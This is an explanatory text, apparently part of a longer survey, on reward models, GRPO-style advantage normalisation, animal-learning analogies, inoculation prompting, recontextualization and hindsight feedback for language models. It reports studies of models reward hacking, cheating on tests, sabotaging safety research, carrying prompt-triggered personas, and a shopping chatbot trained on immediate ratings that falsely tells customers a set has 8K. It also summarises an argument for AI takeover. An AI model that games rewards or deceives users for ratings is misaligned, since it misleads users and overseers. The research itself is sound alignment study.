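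The decoder measures relevance rather than quality. It scored a good response above a stylistic rewrite of it in up to 87.7% of cases, but did no better than chance at separating the responses people chose from those they rejected. A correct refusal of a harmful request can also score as irrelevant, so Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when it conflicts too strongly with the human choice.

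### Testing reward models with the wrong prompt

Giving a reward model the wrong prompt directly tests whether it uses the prompt. Two such tests seem to contradict each other. Mao and colleagues swapped the prompts of pairs from the training data of the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B for others from the same data. The gaps between the scores stayed centred on their original values, as if the prompt hardly mattered. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and under four random ones. For their six reward models, the response's own prompt gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% expected by chance. The wrong prompts lowered the scores by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average.

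The results are compatible because the first test measures the gap between two responses' scores and the second measures the scores themselves. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt, and 1 and −1 under an unrelated one. Both scores fall by 4, so the reward model has clearly detected the mismatch, but the gap is still 2. The shared penalty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, just as the offset c(x) does. A reward model can therefore be very good at detecting off-topic responses and still compare two relevant responses by their length.

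A gap that persists when the prompt changes can be legitimate, since correct spelling is an advantage under almost any prompt. A fairer test uses prompts that both responses could answer, with each prompt favouring a different response. *RMGAP* (2026) does this with sets of four responses that differ in style. Each response has its own prompt, written in three different wordings. In one set, about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation that suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time, so it could put the right one first for only one of the four prompts, in any wording.

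Mathematics adds a complication, because a worked solution often reveals what the question was. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had language models write several solutions to each problem, and used a reward model to pick one. They then repeated the selection after removing the question from the reward model's input, or after exchanging it for a question from another problem. These reward models predict whether a solution is correct, and they learned from labels of right and wrong rather than from preferences. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions, as a percentage, on four sets of problems:

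| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |

Removing the question had little effect on the Skywork models, and the Llama model kept about 70% of its benefit. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is consistent and complete, and rely less than expected on understanding the problem. This conclusion has limits, because supplying the wrong question eliminated the Llama model's benefit and nearly all of the larger Skywork model's. These two models therefore do compare the solution with the question when they have one. The smaller Skywork model kept about half its benefit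 even with the wrong question, so it comes closest to ignoring the prompt.

### Comparing responses within a group

The developer can also remove the prompt's share of the reward when updating the policy, by subtracting the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. This average is a baseline, so it shouldn't depend on the response whose reward it corrects.

The leave-one-out method, or RLOO, scores each response against the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the average of the whole group, including that response. Neither method needs a critic, which takes a lot of compute to train for a large language model. In the usual form of GRPO, every token in a response receives the same advantage.

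Suppose a model gives eight responses to a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six are correct, the group average is 0.75, so each correct response has an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and each wrong one has 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. If only one of eight is correct on a harder problem, the average is 0.125, so the correct response gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. A correct answer earns much more credit on the harder problem because it is further above what the policy usually achieves there.

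GRPO's average includes the response's own reward. This makes every advantage slightly smaller, which a slightly larger step size makes up for, so it is harmless even though it seems to break the rule about baselines. In the group with six correct responses, the leave-one-out advantages are 1 − 5/7 = +0.286 and 0 − 6/7 = −0.857, which are GRPO's figures multiplied by 8/7. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the leave-one-out advantages are always G/(G − 1) times GRPO's for a group of G responses.

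Subtracting the group average also removes the arbitrary offset in the reward model's scores. If every score for a prompt is 10 points too high, so is the average, and the error cancels. In the selection experiment, subtracting a prompt's average score discarded useful information, because the aim was to find the best responses in a whole dataset. In a policy update, that information is mostly noise, since the policy doesn't choose its prompts.

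Comparing responses within a group corrects for an easy prompt, but it can't correct a reward model that judges the responses badly. The part of the score that ignores the prompt remains after the comparison because it differs between responses in the same group. If a reward model gives 2 extra points to any long response, for example, the long responses in each group get higher advantages than they deserve, and the policy learns to write at length.

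### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO as originally published has a second step. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of correct responses. The standard deviation is 0.433 with six correct responses out of eight and 0.331 with one:

| Correct out of eight | Advantage of a correct / wrong response | Standard deviation | Advantages after division |
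|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 6 | +0.25 / −0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 / −0.38 |

The division doubles the advantages in the evenly split group but triples them in the group with one correct response. A group with seven correct responses has the same standard deviation, so its advantages also triple. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a question-level difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions get more weight. Dividing by a standard deviation is common in reinforcement learning, but developers usually calculate it over a whole batch, so every question has the same divisor. The paper's corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

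The division increases the influence of an almost decided prompt, but a contested prompt still has more. In a group of eight responses with one correct, the sizes of the advantages add up to 1.75 before the division and 5.29 after it. For an evenly split group, the totals are 4 and 8. The lopsided group's total therefore rises from 44% of the even group's to 66%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, overstates this effect when it describes the formula as giving heavy weight to almost decided prompts and very little to contested ones. That description fits the single unusual response in the lopsided group, which gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with a size of 1 for each advantage in the even group, but it doesn't fit the lopsided group as a whole.

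*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division changes the goal of training. With large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate p over all prompts, while GRPO raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p). The slope of this function, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is greatest when p is close to 0 or 1. In GRPO, raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% therefore counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%.

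This can change which policy counts as better. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 3% and lower it on another from 50% to 47%. The average success rate would fall, so the update is bad by Dr. GRPO's measure. It is good by GRPO's measure, under which the gain on the first prompt is 0.148 and the loss on the second is 0.060. If a policy can learn to solve every prompt, that policy is best by both measures. Otherwise, the choice of measure depends on what the developers want. Extra weight on hard prompts may be useful, because a rare correct answer is an example of something the policy seldom does. But GRPO's formula gives prompts that the policy solves 99% of the time as much extra weight as those it solves 1% of the time, which is harder to justify.

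The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't show whether dividing by the standard deviation is harmful, because they tested its removal together with another change. GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. In training on mathematics problems, it reached rewards similar to GRPO's, with much shorter wrong answers. The shorter answers are what one would expect from removing the division by length.

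Dividing by the standard deviation has another drawback when the rewards come from a reward model. Suppose four responses score 2.00 and the other four 2.02, a difference that may well be noise. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages become −1 and +1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong. But if a reward model spreads its scores more widely on some prompts than on others for no good reason, the division removes that difference. The case for dividing is therefore stronger with learned scores than with an exact check, where a reward of 1 means the same for every prompt.

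### When every response gets the same reward

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero. Training programs commonly discard such a group, and the policy learns nothing from those eight responses.

The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is now the policy's true success rate on the prompt. For groups of eight:

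| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% |

How often a prompt's group is mixed often matters more for hard prompts than the division does. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts contributed to training with groups of eight. Easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run, and prompts labelled "unlearnable" to 2.14. When prompts did contribute, the division multiplied their advantages by an average of 2.84 for "unlearnable" prompts and 2.43 for easy ones. The division therefore slightly favoured the hard prompts, which had less influence mainly because their groups were rarely mixed.

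Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but they require more responses. With 64 responses instead of eight, a prompt with a 1% success rate produces a mixed group 47% of the time. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, keeps drawing prompts until it has filled the batch with mixed groups, which also requires extra responses. Predicting which prompts will give mixed results before the policy writes anything takes less computation. *ThinkPrior* (2026) makes a first estimate from another model's success on the same prompts and updates it during training. The method also tracks how uncertain each estimate is, because an estimated success rate of 50% could mean that the policy succeeds half the time, in which case almost every group will be mixed, or that it either always solves the prompt or always fails and nobody knows which, in which case no group will be.

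Discarding groups also changes what the remaining advantages mean. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, a wrong answer is almost as good as the policy's average, so its true advantage is −0.01. But any group that remains has at least one correct answer out of eight, so its average is at least 0.125, and each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.125 or lower. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this bias and shows that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove it. The bias appears when the remaining groups are taken by themselves. The discarded groups would have contributed zero, so if the only other step is to subtract the average, the expected update over all groups is still correct apart from the constant factor of 7/8. But in any short stretch of training, most groups for such a prompt produce no update, and the rest produce an exaggerated one.

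The corrected formulas have not replaced the original one. *What Broke & Why* teaches Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as fixes to GRPO, while the measurements in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* come from training that still divided by the standard deviation. These works show what researchers study and teach in 2026, but not which version the largest developers use.

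## When a behaviour is rewarded, what in the input does it become tied to?

A correct advantage determines whether an action should become more or less likely after a given input, but not which features of that input should trigger the action later. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward for taking the tunnel on a wet Monday. The update changes weights that also affect its choices on other inputs, so the robot may come to prefer the tunnel in the rain, on Mondays, or all the time. If every wet day in training was a Monday, the rewards can't distinguish between these possibilities.

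Psychologists encountered this problem in animals long before language models existed. If an animal gets food for responding when a light comes on, the light may acquire value of its own, or it may come to trigger the response. The animal may also learn that the response produces the food. All three can look the same during training, so telling them apart takes an experiment designed for that purpose.

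### Pigeons that peck away their food

Pigeons will learn to peck a lit disc, called a key, even if pecking earns nothing. Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before delivering grain, whatever the bird did. According to the review *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. In control groups, where the light did not precede food, pigeons did not peck reliably.

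The food might still have rewarded some early, accidental pecks. Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, tested this by making a peck turn off the light and cancel the food for that trial, so that pecking had a negative advantage. Most of the birds pecked less than before but did not stop, and lost a significant amount of food (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014, *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*). Psychologists call this negative automaintenance. The usual explanation is that the light becomes attractive because it predicts food, and regains its attraction whenever the bird holds back and food follows.

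The pigeons did learn something about the rule. When a second lit key was available on which pecks had no effect, they could move their pecks to it. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared red-key trials, in which a peck cancelled the food, with white-key trials, in which pecking made no difference. They gave each bird food as often on white-key trials as it obtained food on red-key trials, so the amount of food couldn't explain any difference. The birds were sensitive to the rule, although it didn't eliminate pecking. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) found that rewarding particular pecks changed the frequency of long pecks but not of short ones. They proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding pattern, and that only long pecks depend on their consequences.

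A later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues found much less of the self-defeating pecking. Lesaint and colleagues offered a possible reason in a model with two learning systems. One system predicts the consequences of each action and computes an advantage, here the action's value minus that of the best available action. The other learns a value for each visible feature, such as the key, and ignores what the action does. The model scores an action as

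(1 − w) · advantage + w · value of the feature the action is directed at,

where w is the weight on the second system. Holding back gets no feature bonus. Suppose food is worth 1 and the lit key has acquired a value of 0.5. Pecking has an advantage of −1 and holding back has an advantage of 0. A bird with w = 0.9 scores pecking at −0.1 + 0.45 = +0.35, so it tends to peck. A bird with w = 0.2 scores it at −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 and tends to hold back.

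The two experiments could therefore have had different results because their birds differed. But Lesaint and colleagues tuned the model by hand to reproduce the general pattern. The procedures also differed, since the key in Sanabria's experiment stayed lit after a peck.

### Does the animal know what its response produces?

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. After training, they paired one of the two foods with an injection that causes nausea, so that the rats came to dislike it. They then gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about what the lever produced.

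Rats that had learned to dislike the food they used to earn pressed the lever less than rats that had learned to dislike food they had been given for free. If training had only tied pressing to the sight of the lever, both groups should have pressed equally, because they had the same history with the lever. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced. Adams reported in 1982 that this knowledge can stop affecting behaviour after more training. Making rats dislike the food reduced pressing in those that had earned 100 rewards but not in those that had earned 500, which kept pressing out of habit.

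Like the rats with long training, a policy trained with REINFORCE has a tendency to respond to an input and needs no record of what the response was for. If the reward changes, the tendency persists until new rewards alter it. A learner that plans with a model of its environment can change its choice at once.

### A bad choice or a bad movement

When a reward doesn't come, people also have to decide whether to blame their choice or the way they carried it out. In *Credit Assignment in Movement-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, McDougle, Boggess and colleagues (2016) had people choose repeatedly between two objects, one a safer bet than the other. Some participants chose by pressing a key, so a missing reward could only be due to the object. Others had to reach for the object, so a missing reward could also mean that they had missed it. Participants who pressed keys strongly preferred the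 safer object, while those who reached preferred the riskier one.

Blaming failures on the movement rather than the object could reverse a person's preference between two objects. Suppose one object gives 1 point on 80% of attempts and the other gives 4 points on 20%. Both average 0.8 points per attempt, so a person who dislikes risk will choose the first. Someone who blames every failure on their own reaching will leave failures out of the estimate, value the objects at 1 and 4 points, and may therefore prefer the second.

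The participants might have expected their aim to improve, or a sense of having missed might have blocked the usual learning about the object. To test these explanations, the researchers showed people signs of movement error while telling them that the outcomes didn't depend on their actual movements. The preference for risk remained. People with degeneration of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that processes movement errors, had the same preference whether they pressed keys or reached. Both results favour the second explanation and suggest that people do some of this credit assignment without deliberating.

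### Inoculation prompting

In this section, a language model's action is its whole response. The link that matters is usually between the prompt and that response. The prompt only has to make the response more likely, without acquiring value the way the pigeon's light does.

Developers can use this link when their training data teaches a useful skill along with an unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that passes one visible test but fails on everything else. In **inoculation prompting**, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, leaves the responses unchanged, and trains the model on the altered pairs. When the model later receives ordinary prompts without the request, it shows less of the behaviour than it would have after training on the original pairs.

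Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers whose titles both begin with *Inoculation Prompting*. Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of responses that someone else has written. The update is the same as REINFORCE's with a reward of 1 for every response and no baseline.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included a statement that the model always speaks Spanish, it answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time, but a model trained with the Spanish prompt before every Spanish answer reliably used French.

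They also tested the method on **emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow bad habit leads to bad behaviour in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may begin to express hostility to humans. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this spread on three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code, probably because the added prompt described general malice rather than the coding habit.

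Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2 entirely on code that cheated on its tests. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code while learning less of the cheating. The method also reduced toxic replies, false agreement with users, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. For example, telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way.

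### Why a request reduces learning

Suppose a model cheats on 5% of ordinary coding prompts and on 80% of those that ask it to cheat. Training on a cheating response raises the log-odds of cheating by the step size times one minus the current probability of cheating. The increase is 0.95 times the step size without the request and 0.20 times the step size with it. Because the request already makes cheating likely, training changes the model less, and less of the change carries over to ordinary prompts.

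*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of an implied reward, the logarithm of how many times more likely the training signal makes a response than it was under the original model. Apart from a scaling constant, raising the probability of cheating from 5% to 100% implies a reward of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. The request alone raises the probability to 80%, which accounts for log(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. Training with the request present therefore adds only the remaining 0.2.

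On this account, prompts that produce more of the unwanted behaviour before training should be better at preventing it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four cases. In a fifth, the original Qwen 2 model didn't follow the prompts at all, yet some of them still worked. A project member later suggested, in a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, that what matters is prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a general tendency to cheat.

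A competing explanation is that the model learns the behaviour fully but ties it to the added text, whatever that text says. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can keep a behaviour from appearing when the prompt is absent. The wanted skill can disappear along with the unwanted behaviour. Varying the prompt's wording across examples restored more of both.

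The content of the request still matters. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt that resembled a successful one but didn't mention the fault in the code, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment. In the coding experiments by Wichers and colleagues, unrelated instructions did much worse than requests to cheat. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also compared requests with placebos, using three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Strong requests reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and requests for the bad trait worked better than placebos. Part of the protection remained even with the request present at test time, which would be unexpected if the behaviour were tied only to the added text. Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that vary with the task.

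Reducing a bad behaviour also doesn't teach a model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on false claims about greatest common divisors, where a good response rejects the claim and gives the right answer. Inoculated models rarely did this. If every user in the training data is right, the data contains no examples of correcting a user, and changing the prompt doesn't add any.

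### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and cheating becomes more common because it earns reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models in coding environments with exploitable tests. The models learned reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. They then also reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage safety research. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. This change to the prompt, called inoculation, altered what the models learned along with the hack.

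*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. Over five runs, models that learned to cheat under an ordinary prompt became more misaligned, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But the paper also cites a replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, who found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

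They then tried to give the model permission before this training instead of in the prompt, by first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model defended that view, even in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. An inoculation prompt still helped. Evidently, an opinion the model expresses when asked doesn't have the same effect as a statement in its prompt during training.

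The prompts that work in reinforcement learning can be more general than those that work in fine-tuning. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the paper by Wichers and colleagues, links this to who wrote the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its response with the permission to cheat in its prompt, so the permission may have caused the cheating. In fine-tuning, the developer adds the request to a response that is already written, and a vague request may do little to make that particular response more likely.

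### Generating under one prompt, training under another

**Recontextualization** changes the prompt between generating responses and training on them. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) had a model write responses under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour. They then trained it as if it had written them under prompts that allowed misbehaviour. Any misbehaviour that still occurs becomes tied to prompts that permit it, and the model also sees examples of behaving well under those prompts. The method reduced several ways of exploiting a faulty reward, including writing code to pass incorrect tests.

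Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only if the model trains under the prompt it wrote under, and recontextualization swaps that prompt for another. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of attempts under the strict prompt and 60% under the permissive one, and every response gets a reward of 1. If the model writes its responses under the strict prompt and trains on them under the permissive one, the average change to the log-odds of cheating is proportional to 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.5, when without the swap it would be zero. The model therefore learns to cheat less under the permissive prompt, even though every response got the same reward. Subtracting a baseline of 1 would remove this effect, so with recontextualization the baseline affects what the model learns as well as the noise.

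*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also changes the context of the training data, but labels each prompt with the kind of evaluation that follows. The model is meant to learn how its behaviour should vary with the label, so that a label for stronger oversight leads to better behaviour. The paper's two experiments are small demonstrations.

### Who can bring the behaviour back?

If training ties a behaviour to a request, anyone who makes the request may be able to bring the behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 with data that led it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler's name in 31% of answers when asked for their own. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt,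 seven of the ten gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers. With the training prompt, the rate was close to 100% across the nine models in which inoculation had worked. Some of the models also gave Hitler's name when the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

The last result shows that the behaviour can attach to the words of a prompt more than to its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with a new token for a quarantined environment. The misalignment score rose from 0.21 under the ordinary prompt to 0.51 with a quarantine cue, 0.43 with a simulation cue and 0.38 with a sandbox cue. A negated version of the training prompt often still brought out the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings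 back more of the behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the text of the prompts did, so developers could use it to choose prompts for safety tests.

Defenders of the method can reply that ordinary users see less of the behaviour, and that a model trained without inoculation shows it without any trigger. Dubiński and colleagues accept that the method can still be useful if developers know about the triggers. They also found that triggers were weaker when a model trained on its own responses. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own responses or another model's. Under the exact training prompt, it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after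 training on the other model's. After training on its own responses, it gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite versions of the prompt. Training on a model's own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a dependable fix.

Wichers and colleagues tested compliance with bad requests directly and found that inoculation increased it in two of six models. One of these, Qwen 2.5, also became more likely to follow harmful instructions unrelated to coding. The researchers suggest adding examples of refusal to the training data.

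Other researchers have tried to make the trigger narrower or harder to reach. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the prompt to only part of the data. In one of its set-ups, the unwanted habit of writing in capitals scored 90.6 out of 100 under the training prompt but only 14.0 under other requests for capitals. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written request with a learned label that users can't type. In one model, none of 1,040 typed system prompts reproduced the internal state that the label caused. But the method failed on false agreement and toxic replies, and in some models typed descriptions of test cheating still triggered the cheating. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses added weights instead of a prompt, partly because many written requests fail to bring out the trait.

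Another approach is to limit how much training changes the model's behaviour outside the training context. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trains a model under a task-specific prompt while keeping its responses under the default prompt close to the original model's. Without this constraint, the model cheated on 49.8% of coding tasks under its training prompt. The constraint suppressed cheating under every prompt tested, including the training prompt, and preserved the gain in accuracy.

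### Is reward a goal for the model?

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether reward becomes the learner's goal. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward changes the computations behind an action and does not itself become the goal. In REINFORCE, the policy need not observe the reward, which only scales an update that strengthens whatever led to the action. If the robot took the tunnel because of the rain, the reward strengthens its response to rain. To start seeking reward, the robot would first have to choose an action for the sake of reward and then be rewarded for it.

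Jose and Stastny's results support the claim that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. Their models earned reward for the same kind of cheating with and without inoculation, but only one group became broadly misaligned. In another test, they first trained a model on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to give more consequence-based answers to moral questions, although nothing in the reward concerned moral philosophy.

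In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had a model write solutions under a prompt that encouraged cheating, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt. The model cheated more afterwards. The remaining solutions were honest, but the reasoning that led to them could still contain thoughts about cheating, and training strengthened those thoughts too.

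Critics answer that describing one update doesn't settle what kind of model many updates will produce. In *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argued that a capable model which understands its training can score highest by working out what its evaluators will reward. Wherever their judgements differ from what the developers intended, training favours the model that follows the judgements. Some learners also use reward as a goal by design, because they plan by predicting it. Turner's argument is strongest for policy gradient methods, which don't plan this way.

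Both sides can accept that reward strengthens the computations behind an action, but they disagree about which computation the rewarded responses share. If a model trains on thousands of tasks with different checks, a separate habit could succeed on each task, but a habit of working out what is being graded could succeed on all of them and be strengthened every time. The inoculation results don't rule this out, since cheating on a test already requires some attention to how the test works.

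Researchers could adapt the devaluation experiment by telling a trained model that a familiar check no longer affects its reward, then seeing whether it still writes code to satisfy that check. The model should continue if the behaviour is a habit tied to the prompt, but change its response if it was writing that code for the reward. But a model that follows instructions might also change its response, so the test would need a comparison that tells the model the reward has changed without suggesting what the user wants.

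## What goes wrong when responses are judged before their consequences are known?

The inoculation experiments kept the reward fixed and changed what the model learned from it. The reward itself can also be wrong, often because it comes too early. Suppose a chatbot recommends a television. The recommendation is good if the customer ends up with one that does what they need. Someone who rates the conversation as soon as it ends doesn't yet know whether that will happen, so the rating is partly a forecast. Most of what the rater knows about the television came from the chatbot, so a response can earn a high rating by making the rater expect a good result, even if it doesn't lead to one.

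For example, suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and none of the sets on sale has it. A purchase is worth 1 if the set meets the need and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The action is the chatbot's whole response:

| Response | Customer's forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| None of these sets has 8K | 0 | 0 |
| This set has 8K (false, but the customer is 95% sure it is true) | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = +0.90 | −1 |

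A reward based on the forecast is 0.9 higher for the false claim, although the honest answer is better by 1. Comparing responses within a group, as GRPO does, doesn't help, because the inflated forecast applies to only one response and raises its advantage. As training continues, the policy gets better at whatever raises the forecast. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

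Judging a response before its consequences are known does harm when the response itself can cause errors in the evaluator's forecast. An evaluator whose forecasts were right on average could score a response immediately and lose nothing. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt is also harmless, because it acts like a baseline.

### Foresight and hindsight values

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, defined the two kinds of judgement formally. After the conversation ends, the user acts for some further period, and the user's utility is the discounted sum of the rewards in that period. Write EU(s,z) for the expected utility when the world is in state s and the conversation has left the user in state of mind z. The state of mind matters because it affects what the user does next. Then:

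- The **foresight value** is the average of EU(s,z) over the states s that the user believes in, given z.
- The **hindsight value** is the average of EU(s,z) over the states s that a separate world model predicts.

A world model predicts what happens after an action. Here it is a language model whose prompt leaves out the conversation. Under both the foresight value and the hindsight value, the conversation can change what the customer buys, and good advice is credited through this effect. The foresight value also includes the conversation's effect on what the customer believes the television can do, which the hindsight value removes.

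In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user talks to a chatbot and makes a choice. A world model then simulates the result, and an evaluator judges the conversation using that result.

The world model doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong about the resolution of 20% of sets, the false claim has an average simulated result of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, still worse than the honest answer's 0. The chatbot can't increase the error by what it tells the customer, but it could exploit an existing one. If the world model consistently overrated one brand, training would favour steering customers towards that brand. The evaluator also still reads the conversation, so a charming reply may raise the rating regardless of the result.

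Liang and colleagues also proved that when an evaluator looks only N steps ahead, the measured difference in utility between two policies is off by at most γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a largest possible return of 10. The bound covers consequences that come too late to be counted, but not mistakes in the simulation.

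### Training a shopping assistant

The experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot's prompt contained the full details, including which features the seller hadn't specified, but the customer had to ask for them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the results and judged the service.

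For each kind of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons. In each one, the simulated customer dealt with two chatbots and said which had given the better service, either at once or after learning the outcome. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the customer learned only part of the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers then trained the chatbots with either PPO, a policy gradient method that uses a reward model, or DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

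True utility is measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. For a suitable purchase, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the only two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and the second 0.77.

These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction ratings also rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

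| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but most would have been better off buying nothing. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new responses during training, which gives it more chances to find persuasive ones. PPO with hindsight still reached a utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the 70B model. In the restaurant and course settings, training Llama-3-8B with immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while training it with hindsight raised utility.

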